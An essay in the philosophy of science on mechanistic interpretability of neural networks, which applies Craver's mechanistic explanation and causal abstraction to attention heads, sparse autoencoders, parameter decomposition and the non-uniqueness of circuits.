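A negative contribution is different from an inhibitory interaction. The Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit for "Mary", but they do so by adding a negative term to a sum. Apart from a rescaling step just before the logits, the direct contributions of all the heads add up, and in this respect the heads are an aggregate. The organisation lies elsewhere, for example in how earlier components make the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Whether a network is an aggregate or a mechanism therefore depends on which ψ we want to explain, and a researcher who measures only direct contributions to a logit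 has picked a ψ for which the network is closer to an aggregate.

### Three ways to describe what a part does

The heart distributes oxygen and calories to the body, pumps blood through the circulatory system, expels blood and contracts. Each of these descriptions depends less on the heart's surroundings than the one before. The heart can't distribute oxygen if the blood contains none, and expelling blood doesn't make it circulate unless the arteries and veins are suitably connected. Contracting is the only one of these activities that the heart does by itself.

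Craver calls a description *contextual* to the extent that it refers to things outside the part, and *isolated* if it refers to nothing beyond the part's boundary. A *constitutive* description explains how the part's own components produce its activity. The distinction exposes an ambiguity in Cummins, who didn't make clear whether a part's function is the capacity itself or the role that singles the capacity out. Someone may know that spark plugs make sparks without knowing what the sparks do in an engine.

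| Description | The heart | A Name Mover Head |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | pumps blood through the circulatory system | helps GPT-2 small rate "Mary" above "John" |
| Isolated | contracts | adds a vector to the residual stream, computed from the vectors it attends to |
| Constitutive | the heart's muscles contract in an organised way | the head's matrices set its attention and transform what it passes on |

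"Copies names" belongs somewhere between the first two rows. The vector that the head adds raises the logit of a name only because of the network's final matrix, which isn't part of the head. Similarly, the heart can't expel blood unless it is supplied with blood, which isn't part of the heart. The copying test also needed the final matrix, although it seemed to examine only the head's mapping.

The three descriptions connect levels. For Craver, something is at a lower level than a mechanism if it is one of the mechanism's components, and its activity is then a stage in what the mechanism does. These levels are not the layers of a network. A head in layer 3 isn't part of a head in layer 9, and if both belong to the same circuit, they are at the same level and act at different stages. Craver summed up his advice to researchers as "Up for roles, down for mechanisms". We understand how a part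 fits into a mechanism when we have described it in all three ways and the descriptions agree.

### Constitutive explanation

The philosopher Wesley Salmon called an explanation etiological if it cites earlier causes, as when we explain John's heart disease by his smoking and diet, and the processes through which they damaged his heart. A constitutive explanation describes how the organised activities of a thing's parts make up what it does, as the contractions of the heart's muscles make up its pumping. Craver added contextual explanation, which shows how a part fits into a larger mechanism. For a Name Mover Head, the etiological explanation describes its training, the constitutive one describes its matrices, and the contextual one describes how it fits into the rest of the circuit. If we want to explain the whole network's preference for "Mary", however, a description of the circuit is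 the constitutive explanation.

According to Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007), a good constitutive explanation describes "all and only" the entities, activities, properties and organisational features that are relevant to the phenomenon (quoted in Baumgartner and Casini, *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, 2025). Relevance here means belonging to the mechanism, and Craver's test for it is, roughly, whether changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole and vice versa.

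A description of a network can easily satisfy "all." Millière and Buckner point out that one could in principle write out a language model as a single enormous mathematical function. The formula would be complete but useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context, since it wouldn't separate the operations that matter from the rest. Circuits, by contrast, usually leave out parts that matter. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes no blocks of neurons, although their own copying test began with the output of the first such block.

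Craver also had terms for explanations that fall short, which Weiskopf (2011) sets out in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*. A sketch has gaps, or covers them with filler words such as "control" and "process". A schema has fewer gaps, and a complete model omits nothing relevant. The label "obscuring information", given to one of the deception features in Qwen3-4B, is such a filler term. A separate scale runs from how-possibly models, which are guesses about what might produce the phenomenon, to how-actually models, which describe the real parts. Weiskopf argues that this second scale measures evidence, because a guess can be correct from the start, and research changes how much reason we have to believe it.

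### Is a functional analysis only a sketch?

Cummins allowed analyses that mention no parts, such as the steps of a multiplication. In a 2001 paper, Craver treated flow diagrams as useful rough drafts, often too vague to show how anything could fill the boxes. In 2011 he and Gualtiero Piccinini argued that functional analyses in general are sketches of mechanisms. Piccinini called them "elliptical mechanistic explanations" in his post announcing the paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*.

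Rumana (2025) reconstructs the argument in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*. Everything that happens in a system happens to or through some object, and neither the event nor the object's part in it can exist without the other. If we describe only what happens, we therefore leave out something the behaviour depends on. Adding the missing objects turns the functional analysis into a mechanistic explanation, which suggests that the two were never different kinds of explanation. Craver (2007) had already given another reason to include the objects. A diagram can turn the right inputs into the right outputs even if nothing in the system corresponds to its boxes, and then it either redescribes the phenomenon or shows only how it might come about.

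Weiskopf agrees that a diagram of that sort explains nothing, but he denies that we have to find components to rule it out. If we analyse a child's ability to divide into abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add, we can look for separate evidence of those abilities without examining the child's brain. He also describes successful psychological models whose components may match no part of the brain. Two models of how people sort things into categories, ALCOVE and SUSTAIN, contain gates through which attention affects the process. The models require only that attention has this effect, and there may be no place in the brain where it happens.

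Another of Weiskopf's examples is less convincing. JIM, a model of how people recognise objects, makes its cells fire in synchrony by connecting them with links of infinite speed, which its designers knew was unrealistic. Craver could fairly call these links a filler for whatever synchronises real neurons. Weiskopf says that fillers are meant to be replaced and that the designers had no clear plan to replace the links, but the lack of a plan doesn't make the links more explanatory.

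Shapiro (2017), in *Mechanism or Bust?*, has what seems to me a simpler and better case, an experiment that Sternberg published in 1969.

In Sternberg's experiment, as Rumana describes it, people saw a list of numbers and, after a delay, a test number, then said whether the test number had been on the list. They took equally long whether or not it had been. If they had stopped at a match, they would have been quicker on average when there was one, so Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list before answering. Checking the whole list explains why the times were equal, and it is hard to see how adding facts about neurons would improve that explanation.

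Rumana concedes the point for questions of this contrasting form, and also for general explanations of a type of behaviour, which different mechanisms might produce in different individuals. On this view, the sketch argument still holds for a full explanation of a single event, where everything that made a difference is relevant. This division seems sensible, and it fits the complaint in *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* that Piccinini and Craver defended a claim about what functional analyses are by appealing to what they should be.

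Suppose someone explains GPT-2 small's answer with this flow chart: list the names, cross out any that appears twice, and give the one that is left. The chart doesn't mention any head, layer or direction. For Piccinini and Craver, it is at best a sketch until researchers find what in the network does the listing and crossing out. If nothing does, the chart describes a procedure the network doesn't use. For Weiskopf and Shapiro, the chart could fully explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", as long as there is good evidence that the model works this way.

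Some of that evidence could come from behaviour alone. A rival flow chart might cross out only the most recent name, which also leaves "Mary". The two charts differ on "When Mary and John went to the store and Mary felt tired, John gave a drink to". Both names appear twice, so the first chart gives no answer, while the second still gives "Mary". Weiskopf is right that we can test a flow chart without knowing its components.

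The two sides therefore agree that a flow chart needs more support than a fit with the original data. They disagree about whether anything is missing once it has that support. This disagreement matters a great deal for brains, because it is difficult to match a psychological model to neurons. In a network, researchers can record and change every activation, so they have less excuse for stopping at the flow chart. They also can't infer GPT-2 small's procedure from its timing, as Sternberg did with people, because it performs the same operations on every text of a given length.

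The disagreement also depends on what can count as a component. Weiskopf claims that the boxes in a good model may not match any distinct and fairly localised part, such as an ion channel. If a direction across hundreds of activations can be a component, a flow chart may match a network's components even though no single neuron or head carries out any of its steps.

### Mechanistic explanation applied to AI

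Many methods for explaining AI systems answer narrow questions, such as which parts of an input affected one decision. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that such answers don't give people the understanding of how a system works that they need to predict what it will do with new inputs. Their example is CLIP, an image model that could mistake an apple for a phone if the apple had a label saying "phone" on it. Highlighting the label shows what misled the model but not why. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text, which explained the mistake and made similar ones predictable.

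Kästner and Crook propose that researchers study complex trained networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a capacity down into simpler ones, finding the parts responsible for each, and then building the system up again from what they have learned. Their main example is the work of Chris Olah's team on neurons that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The team traced these neurons' connections back through the early layers to the input. To check that the neurons weren't responding only to particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial images and found that they responded to curves regardless of colour or fill. One member then set a network's weights by hand to follow the structure the team had described, and its curve detectors responded very much like the trained ones.

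The hand-built version is good evidence about organisation in Craver's sense, since the right parts with the wrong connections would not have worked. But Kästner and Crook want an account of how a system works as a whole, and the example supports less than that. As they describe it, the curve study explains how the network detects curves but not how detecting curves helps it classify a picture. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, defends the same approach with the same example but is more cautious about scale. The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, while the whole network, Rabiza notes, has between 5 and 6 million.

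Rabiza also considers whether a neural network is a mechanism at all. Craver's standard seems to require structural detail, but a network is an abstract specification that can run on many kinds of hardware, which usually multiply matrices rather than contain a physical node for each neuron. Rabiza accepts that functional analyses of networks are therefore mechanism sketches, but argues that the missing physical details seldom matter for explaining a model's decisions.

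This seems to concede too much. Craver's standard covers only relevant details. If GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" by the same margin on any working chip, the chip's design isn't relevant to that preference, and an explanation can omit it. But the explanation would have a gap if it omitted the heads that direct the Name Mover Heads' attention. Weiskopf objects more generally that the scale from sketch to complete model mixes harmless abstraction with the omission of real parts. Millière and Buckner avoid the problem by placing mechanistic interpretability at the level of the algorithm. On their account, it ignores engineering details, but researchers still have to find the components that carry out each step and confirm their roles by intervening on them.

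Craver later co-wrote *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* (Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, 2025), which discusses the related question of whether a network can explain how the brain sees. Here the network is the proposed explanation rather than the thing to be explained. According to the paper, a single model is rarely a complete explanation, and it is better to ask how much a model explains, and about which phenomenon, than whether it explains. For example, a taste for ultra-processed food partly explains a person's weight. This suggests treating "all and only" as an ideal rather than a minimum requirement.

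They also want modellers to state which features of a model they attribute to the brain. Nobody believes, for instance, that a layer has as many units as the matching brain area has neurons. Researchers who publish circuits could likewise say which boxes in the diagram they take to be real components of the network and which stand for something they have yet to find.

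## What are the parts of a neural network?

Craver's components have locations, shapes and sizes, but an attention head has none of these in any useful sense. A head is part of a program, and the chip running it may split the head's arithmetic among many processing units, use the same units for another head a moment later, and store the results wherever memory is free. Two copies of GPT-2 small on different machines have the same 144 heads but share no physical parts. If only physical parts can be components of a mechanism, then nothing that interpretability researchers study is a component, including heads.

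Cummins's looser notion of a part avoids the difficulty, since his x can be anything with the right capacity. But he also accepted some analyses that mention no parts. This is too loose for our purposes, because we want to distinguish a network in which some part compares the first pair of inputs from a network that merely behaves as if one did.

A stricter reply is that a computational part is a variable in a causal model. Geiger and colleagues defend a version of this view. The output of head 9.9 at a given position can take different values, it depends on some variables and affects others, and a researcher can change it. The effect of that change depends on the new value, not on which chip stores it. The variables also keep the order and fixed connections that play the role of location in a network. But there are too many variables. The sum of two heads' outputs is also a variable, and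 so is the first number in one head's output minus the fifth number in another's. We need a way to decide which variables are parts.

### Translating a network into a simpler model

Causal abstraction is the main formal tool for this. A causal model, in the simple form needed here, is a set of variables, each with a range of values and a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. We run the model by starting with the variables that depend on no others and working forward. We intervene on a variable by replacing its rule with a constant and running the model again. Activation patching is an intervention in which the constant is the variable's value on another input.

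The thirteen-variable network that judges whether two pairs match is a causal model. So is a much simpler circuit with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, and three gates. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 if they are not, B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄, and C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. Geiger and colleagues translate the network into the circuit as follows:

| Circuit | Network | Translation |
|---|---|---|
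| A₁ to A₄ | x₁ to x₄ | the same value |
| B₁ | h₁ and h₂ | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| B₂ | h₃ and h₄ | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| C | y | 1 if y is 0, otherwise 0 |

The circuit has nothing that corresponds to k₁, k₂, k₃ or k₄. A translation may leave variables out, but it may not assign the same network variable to two circuit variables.

For the circuit to be an abstraction of the network, two routes must lead to the same place. On one route we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the other we translate the intervention, carry it out on the circuit and run that. In symbols, with L for the network, H for the circuit, i for an intervention, τ for the translation of values and ω for the translation of interventions:

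τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), only the first pair is unequal, so y is 0.01 and C is 0. Setting h₁ and h₂ to zero changes y to 0, which translates to C = 1. In the circuit, the same intervention sets B₁ to 1. B₂ is already 1, so C becomes 1 and the routes agree. They agree in every other case too, because the rest of the network depends only on the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, and it gives the correct output for all four combinations of those sums.

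The translation must leave out some values. If we set h₁ and h₂ both to 1, the table gives B₁ the value 1, meaning "equal". But their sum is 2, and the network responds as it would to an unequal pair. No input puts h₁ and h₂ in that state, and Geiger and colleagues allow a translation to be undefined for such values. Even in this tidy case, then, "h₁ and h₂ register whether the first pair differs" is true only for states the network can reach without intervention.

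Agreement between the routes is also not enough to locate a part. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact transformation can satisfy the equation without assigning each high-level variable to its own group of low-level variables. An abstraction that includes such an assignment, as in the table, is usually called *constructive*.

### A second description that fits equally well

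Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit for the same task. It has the same inputs, and D₁ compares the first pair as B₁ does. But D₂ computes the final result directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂, so nothing in the circuit depends on D₁.

We can translate between the two circuits without losing information. B₁ is the same as D₁, and B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. For example, if the first pair is unequal and the verdict is "no match", the second pair must be equal. We can also translate interventions, though a simple one does not always translate into another simple one. To imitate setting B₁ to 1, we have to set D₁ to 1 and also rewrite the rule for D₂ so that it depends only on A₃ and A₄. If we allow operations of this kind, the two circuits fit the same systems.

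Yet the circuits support different claims about function. In the first, comparing the first pair helps produce the answer, whereas in the second, ablating the part that does the comparing would change nothing. We can choose between them for the hand-built network, because setting h₁ and h₂ to zero changes eight of the 16 answers. The first circuit predicts this result, provided that we intervene only by fixing the values of parts and never by rewriting rules.

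The parts of trained networks are rarely so easy to find. When Geiger and several co-authors studied a network trained on a version of this task, they could not find groups of neurons that corresponded to B₁ and B₂, but they found counterparts to both after rotating the space of a layer's activations. To see why rotation might help, suppose that one neuron holds p − q and another holds p + q. Neither holds p, but half their sum does. Apart from a change of scale, the neurons hold p and q rotated by 45 degrees. To raise p by 1 without changing q, we have to add 1 to both neurons.

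On Geiger, Harding and Icard's account, a network implements an algorithm if we can transform the network's variables into new ones without losing information, and then group the new variables so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the result. Whether a network implements a given algorithm therefore depends heavily on which transformations we allow. We might allow only rotations, or any reversible function.

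### Neurons and heads

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from many of the field's research groups, concludes that dividing a network into neurons, attention heads and layers does not carve it "at its joints". These are the obvious parts to try first because engineers built them.

The main evidence against treating neurons as the parts of a network is that many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has neurons as long as few of them are active at once. For instance, two neurons can represent three features if the features are directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5, which a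 ReLU turns into 0. When two are active, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works well only if that seldom happens. Each neuron in this example responds to more than one feature.

Some researchers still defend treating individual neurons as the parts of a network. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) mentions an essay from Goodfire, an interpretability company, which argues that many neurons in language models are interpretable as they are.

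According to Sharkey and colleagues, heads are no better than neurons as parts, because they can also be polysemantic and a single representation may be spread over several heads or even several layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole heads and blocks of neurons were similar for unrelated tasks, mostly because they contained the same blocks. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but also between inputs to the same task. Whole heads and blocks therefore seem too coarse, and single neurons too fine, to be parts whose roles explain one capacity in particular.

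All of this is consistent with the finding that head 9.9 maps names to the same names, which is a fact about a product of two matrices. But whatever does the copying may not have the same boundary as the head.

### Sparse autoencoders

If directions are better candidates than neurons, we need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Given an activation vector h, it computes a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and uses them to reconstruct h:

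z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinear function that keeps z from going negative and helps make it sparse. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping few entries of z above zero. Each entry of z has a direction, which is a column of W_dec, and researchers usually call the entry and its direction a feature. Ideally, each feature is active on inputs that share something recognisable. The transcoders Lim and colleagues used to study deception are closely related models.

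Many researchers hoped that these features would be the network's true parts. One problem is that the number and kind of features depend on the size of the dictionary (the list of available features), which the researcher chooses. In a larger dictionary, a broad feature tends to split into several narrower ones. Training for sparsity also encourages narrow features. Suppose a network represents "mouse" by adding a direction for animals to a direction for small things. An autoencoder can represent this with one active feature for small animals instead of two separate features, so training may favour the single feature even if the network never treats small animals as a category. At the extreme, as Sharkey and colleagues note, an autoencoder could have a separate feature for every piece of data.

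*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask 2025) reports two tests of whether the features form a complete list of indivisible units. The first test inserted features from a large autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace features that were already there, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder's list was incomplete. The second test trained an autoencoder on the feature directions of another autoencoder. Features from a large autoencoder often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so they are not all indivisible.

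A related problem, called absorption, makes some labels false. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions the example of one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may stay inactive on "lion", so "detects words that start with L" has an exception that nobody would guess from the label.

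Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, making the matched features as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its directions for both reading and writing had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. (The measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of them. Two trained on a smaller model, Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42%. Even when nine autoencoders were compared, about 35% of features appeared in just one. Many of these unshared features had good interpretations, so being able to interpret a feature is weak evidence that the network has such a part. Automatic labels are, if anything, even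 weaker evidence, since other researchers have obtained plausible ones from autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found somewhat more overlap between autoencoders than earlier studies had. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others. The smaller dictionary may explain part of the difference from the earlier results, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as they added features. Most features were either stable, reappearing in nearly every run, or unstable, reappearing in hardly any. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to the model's predictions. The unstable features' labels also more often described superficial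 things such as fragments of words.

Together, the unstable features spanned much the same subspace in every run, so they were not just noise. Similarly, any two arrows in a plane that don't lie along the same line can serve as its axes, and two autoencoders may find different pairs that describe the same plane. In that case, only the plane is a reproducible fact about the network.

Even a perfectly stable dictionary might leave out too much. When OpenAI researchers replaced one set of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of the compute. Sharkey and colleagues also point out that autoencoders decompose activations, while the mechanism that works on those activations is in the weights.

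### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition is a response to that last complaint. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) apply a new version of it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of matrices called subcomponents, each of which responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. An auxiliary network estimates which subcomponents the model needs at each position in a text, and training pushes down the number needed.

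The method's most important requirement is that fully or partly ablating any combination of the subcomponents counted as unnecessary should not change the output. This penalises splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies, each for a different context, with only one copy counted as necessary at a time. Removing all the other copies together would do no harm, but if only some were removed, the rest would add to the output, making it too large and pointing it in the wrong direction. An autoencoder's training, by contrast, often rewards such splitting.

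The method seems to have worked. Braun and colleagues set a limit of 38,912 subcomponents. The method used about 10,000, and the model needed an average of 205 of these at each position. When they varied the limit from half to four times its original size, the number in use stayed roughly the same, while transcoders with larger dictionaries kept splitting their features. A constant number doesn't by itself show that separate runs find the same subcomponents. Most of the subcomponents in the attention layers had weights in every head. Braun and colleagues treat that as only weak evidence that the heads work together, but they also traced particular behaviours, such as attending to the previous token, across several heads.

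The decomposition is far from complete. With only the necessary subcomponents, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after roughly 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition also meets the ablation requirement only partly. When an optimiser spent 20 steps looking for the most damaging way to ablate supposedly unnecessary subcomponents, the model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure, the KL divergence. After 160 steps the divergence was 25, and the output was ruined. The method itself depends on assumptions, including the choice of such simple matrices and a penalty that Braun and colleagues aren't confident is the best one.

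### How many explanations fit one network?

So far we have assumed that better methods would bring us closer to the right parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the field's standards of evidence. They used networks so small that they could examine every candidate explanation. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

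They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to assign every neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found 536 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total. The same neuron can be read as more than one gate. Suppose its activation is the sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1, so that it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. Either reading is acceptable as long as the gates we assign to later neurons are consistent with it.

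Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions as the algorithm's variables would. Many algorithms compute XOR. For example, one checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, while another checks whether the first is 1 without the second or the second without the first. The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

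As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one interpretation by the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one by the second.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four input combinations for an explanation to fit. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though adding gates beyond the fourth made no significant difference. This suggests that richer behaviour reduces the number of explanations, but not necessarily to one. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Complete enumeration is impossible for language models, but they too seem to allow multiple explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*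 (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of certain groups of neurons and found that alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

Some of these alternatives cast more doubt than others on claims about function. If two circuits both include a neuron as an OR gate, they assign it the same function, whatever else they leave out. The 536 readings of a single circuit are more worrying because they assign different functions to the same neuron, and the evidence supports each reading.

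### What if any translation is allowed?

Méloux and colleagues worked with neurons and groups of neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) also allowed any way of dividing a network's activations into parts. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that performs the task. Two of these assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some setting that would produce it.

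Roughly, the proof works because a complicated enough translation can itself run the algorithm. It can identify the input from a layer's activations, compute the algorithm's intermediate values and present them as the network's variables. If we change one of those values, the translation can turn the result back into activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The network fits the algorithm perfectly, but only because we put the algorithm into the translation.

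This happens in practice too. Sutter and colleagues measured how often a network's output after an intervention matched the algorithm's prediction. They tested translations based on single neurons, linear recarvings similar to rotations, and flexible nonlinear functions learned by another network. On the task with two pairs of inputs, the nonlinear translations reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the nonlinear translations reached 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models. They also fitted the algorithm to fully trained Pythia models that were too small to do the task. If we took these translations at face value, we would have to say that parts of an untrained network track the order of names.

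The obvious response is to allow only linear translations. One reason to do so is that a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up a linearly encoded variable in a single step. In the experiments with Pythia 410M, linear translations fit almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained, and the quality of the fit roughly tracked the model's performance. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this into a principled argument for linearity, and some networks do encode information nonlinearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear translations can also go wrong, by linking causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its tasks, with a more flexible kind of linear translation, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.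 A ban on nonlinear recarving also wouldn't have ruled out the thousands of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, because they found them without recarving anything.

Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some translation exists, because we can use the translation to control the network. But they don't think every such implementation explains much. They still judge an explanation by whether it helps with prediction, and a translation that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to help. Some evidence supports this. Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with another set, although translations had done well on new sentences with familiar names. Geiger and colleagues also cite a study in which locating causal variables, using only linear translations, helped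 to predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

This is the better of the two responses because it gives a reason to prefer some translations to others without assuming in advance what form they will take. Its drawback is that how far an explanation generalises is a matter of degree and depends on which new inputs we care about.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models work in the same way without specifying what that way is. They alter parts of each model that don't affect the task and check whether the altered models' activations still resemble the other model's. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, their score (from 0 to 1) averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between them. This fits earlier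 findings that the two families use different circuits. The result suggests there is a fact about how a model does the task even if many descriptions fit it, though it doesn't show what any part does.

### One decomposition or many?

Sharkey and colleagues consider the lack of a well-founded decomposition a central problem for the field, and hope that a theory of why networks generalise might help to supply one. Braun and colleagues set requirements for parameter components and describe those that meet all of them as strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms. Williams and colleagues question whether a unique decomposition exists. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which of these is the real level, and a component at one level is often a whole mechanism at the level below. On this view, which philosophers call explanatory pluralism, feature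 splitting may not be a defect, and we should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Leask likewise suggests that researchers who can't find canonical units might choose the autoencoder size that suits their task.

If there is one correct decomposition of a network, then "head 9.9 copies names" is fully true only if head 9.9 is one of the parts. Suppose the real part turned out to be a pattern of weights that runs through several heads in layer 9. The measurements of head 9.9 would still be correct, but the head would be doing only some of the copying. A claim about function could therefore be wrong because it is about the wrong part, even if every experiment on that part came out as predicted.

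For a pluralist, the claim about head 9.9 is true or false relative to a decomposition, much as Cummins's functions are relative to an analysis. It could still have been false, since the head might have turned out to copy dates. Claims from different decompositions are often compatible. For example, a feature for punctuation and a narrower feature for commas can both be real, just as an organ and its cells are both real.

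Cases where decompositions cut across each other are harder. In one of the two circuits for comparing pairs, the first comparison contributes to the answer, and in the other it has no effect. These findings don't contradict each other, because ablating B₁ and ablating D₁ are different operations, and only ablating D₁ leaves the answer unchanged. But theבclaim "the part that compares the first pair has no effect" is too vague to be judged true or false. Pluralists therefore have to state which decomposition they mean and what removing a part involves more explicitly than researchers usually do. They also need some limit on which decompositions count, or a random network would have parts that track names. Williams and colleagues' emphasis on prediction supplies such a limit, since a translation that fails when the names change is of little use for prediction.

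If there were a single correct decomposition, we would expect different methods, and different runs of the same method, to converge on it as they improved. So far, autoencoder runs have tended to agree less as dictionaries grow. That favours pluralism about individual features, but the reproducible subspaces found in GPT-2 suggest that pluralism needn't extend to everything. The particular axes an autoencoder finds within a subspace matter for claims about a single unstable feature, but not for the claim that a model uses that subspace for some purpose. Before assigning a feature a function, a researcher can train a few more autoencoders to check whether the feature is stable.

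## How can experiments show that a part belongs to the mechanism?

After choosing attention heads as the parts of GPT-2 small, a researcher still has to find out which heads belong to the mechanism for completing the sentence about Mary. Neuroscientists face the same problem with brains, and Craver based his answer in *Explaining the Brain* on the experiments they use to solve it.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

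Let X be a part, φ what the part does, S the whole system and ψ what the system does. Craver's term for the relation we are looking for is constitutive relevance. As Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate the 2007 account, X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if:

- X is part of S
- in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing
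- in those same conditions, some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing

In tests of mutual manipulability, the changes must come from *ideal interventions*, a notion Craver adapted from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention on one variable can affect a second variable only through the first. For example, to test whether a barometer's reading causes storms, we should move the needle by hand. Lowering the air pressure would also change the reading, but it could cause a storm independently of the reading.

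Craver's test gives sufficient conditions for relevance and irrelevance. A part is relevant if changing it changes the mechanism's behavior and changing that behavior changes the part. It is irrelevant if neither is true. If only one is true, the test as Craver stated it doesn't settle whether the part is relevant.

### Interference, stimulation and activation

Craver distinguished three kinds of experiment that neuroscientists use to establish that a part is relevant. For example, the sensory neuron ALML is part of the mechanism that makes the roundworm *C. elegans* back up when something touches its head. Each kind of experiment on this neuron has a counterpart in interpretability research.

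| Experiment | On the worm | On a network |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | disable the neuron, then touch the head | ablate a component, then run the input |
| Stimulation | drive the neuron with a current instead of a touch | patch or steer a component on an input that would not normally put it in that state |
| Activation | touch the head and record from the neuron | run the input and record the component's activation |

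Interference and stimulation experiments are "bottom-up", because the experimenter changes a part and observes the whole. Activation experiments are "top-down", because the experimenter sets the whole system a task and observes a part. *Taxonomies of Experiment II* (2009), a blog post on Craver's scheme, points out that setting the task manipulates the system, even though the experiment may look like mere observation. Similarly, a researcher who records a neural network's activations has chosen the text that produces them.

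We can use activation patching for both stimulation and interference. We copy a head's activation from a sentence about Mary into a sentence about other people to try to produce the effect, and copy in the other direction to try to remove it.

Recording a part's activity is, by itself, weak evidence that the part belongs to the mechanism. *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (Craver, 2002) describes how O'Keefe and Dostrovsky, in the early 1970s, found neurons in the rat hippocampus that fire when the rat enters a particular place facing a particular way. Later researchers recorded from 70 to 150 hippocampal cells at once and could predict the rat's path. But the firing and the navigation might both have been effects of something else. Stronger evidence came from other researchers, who deleted the gene for a receptor in one region of the hippocampus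 and found that the mice had difficulty learning.

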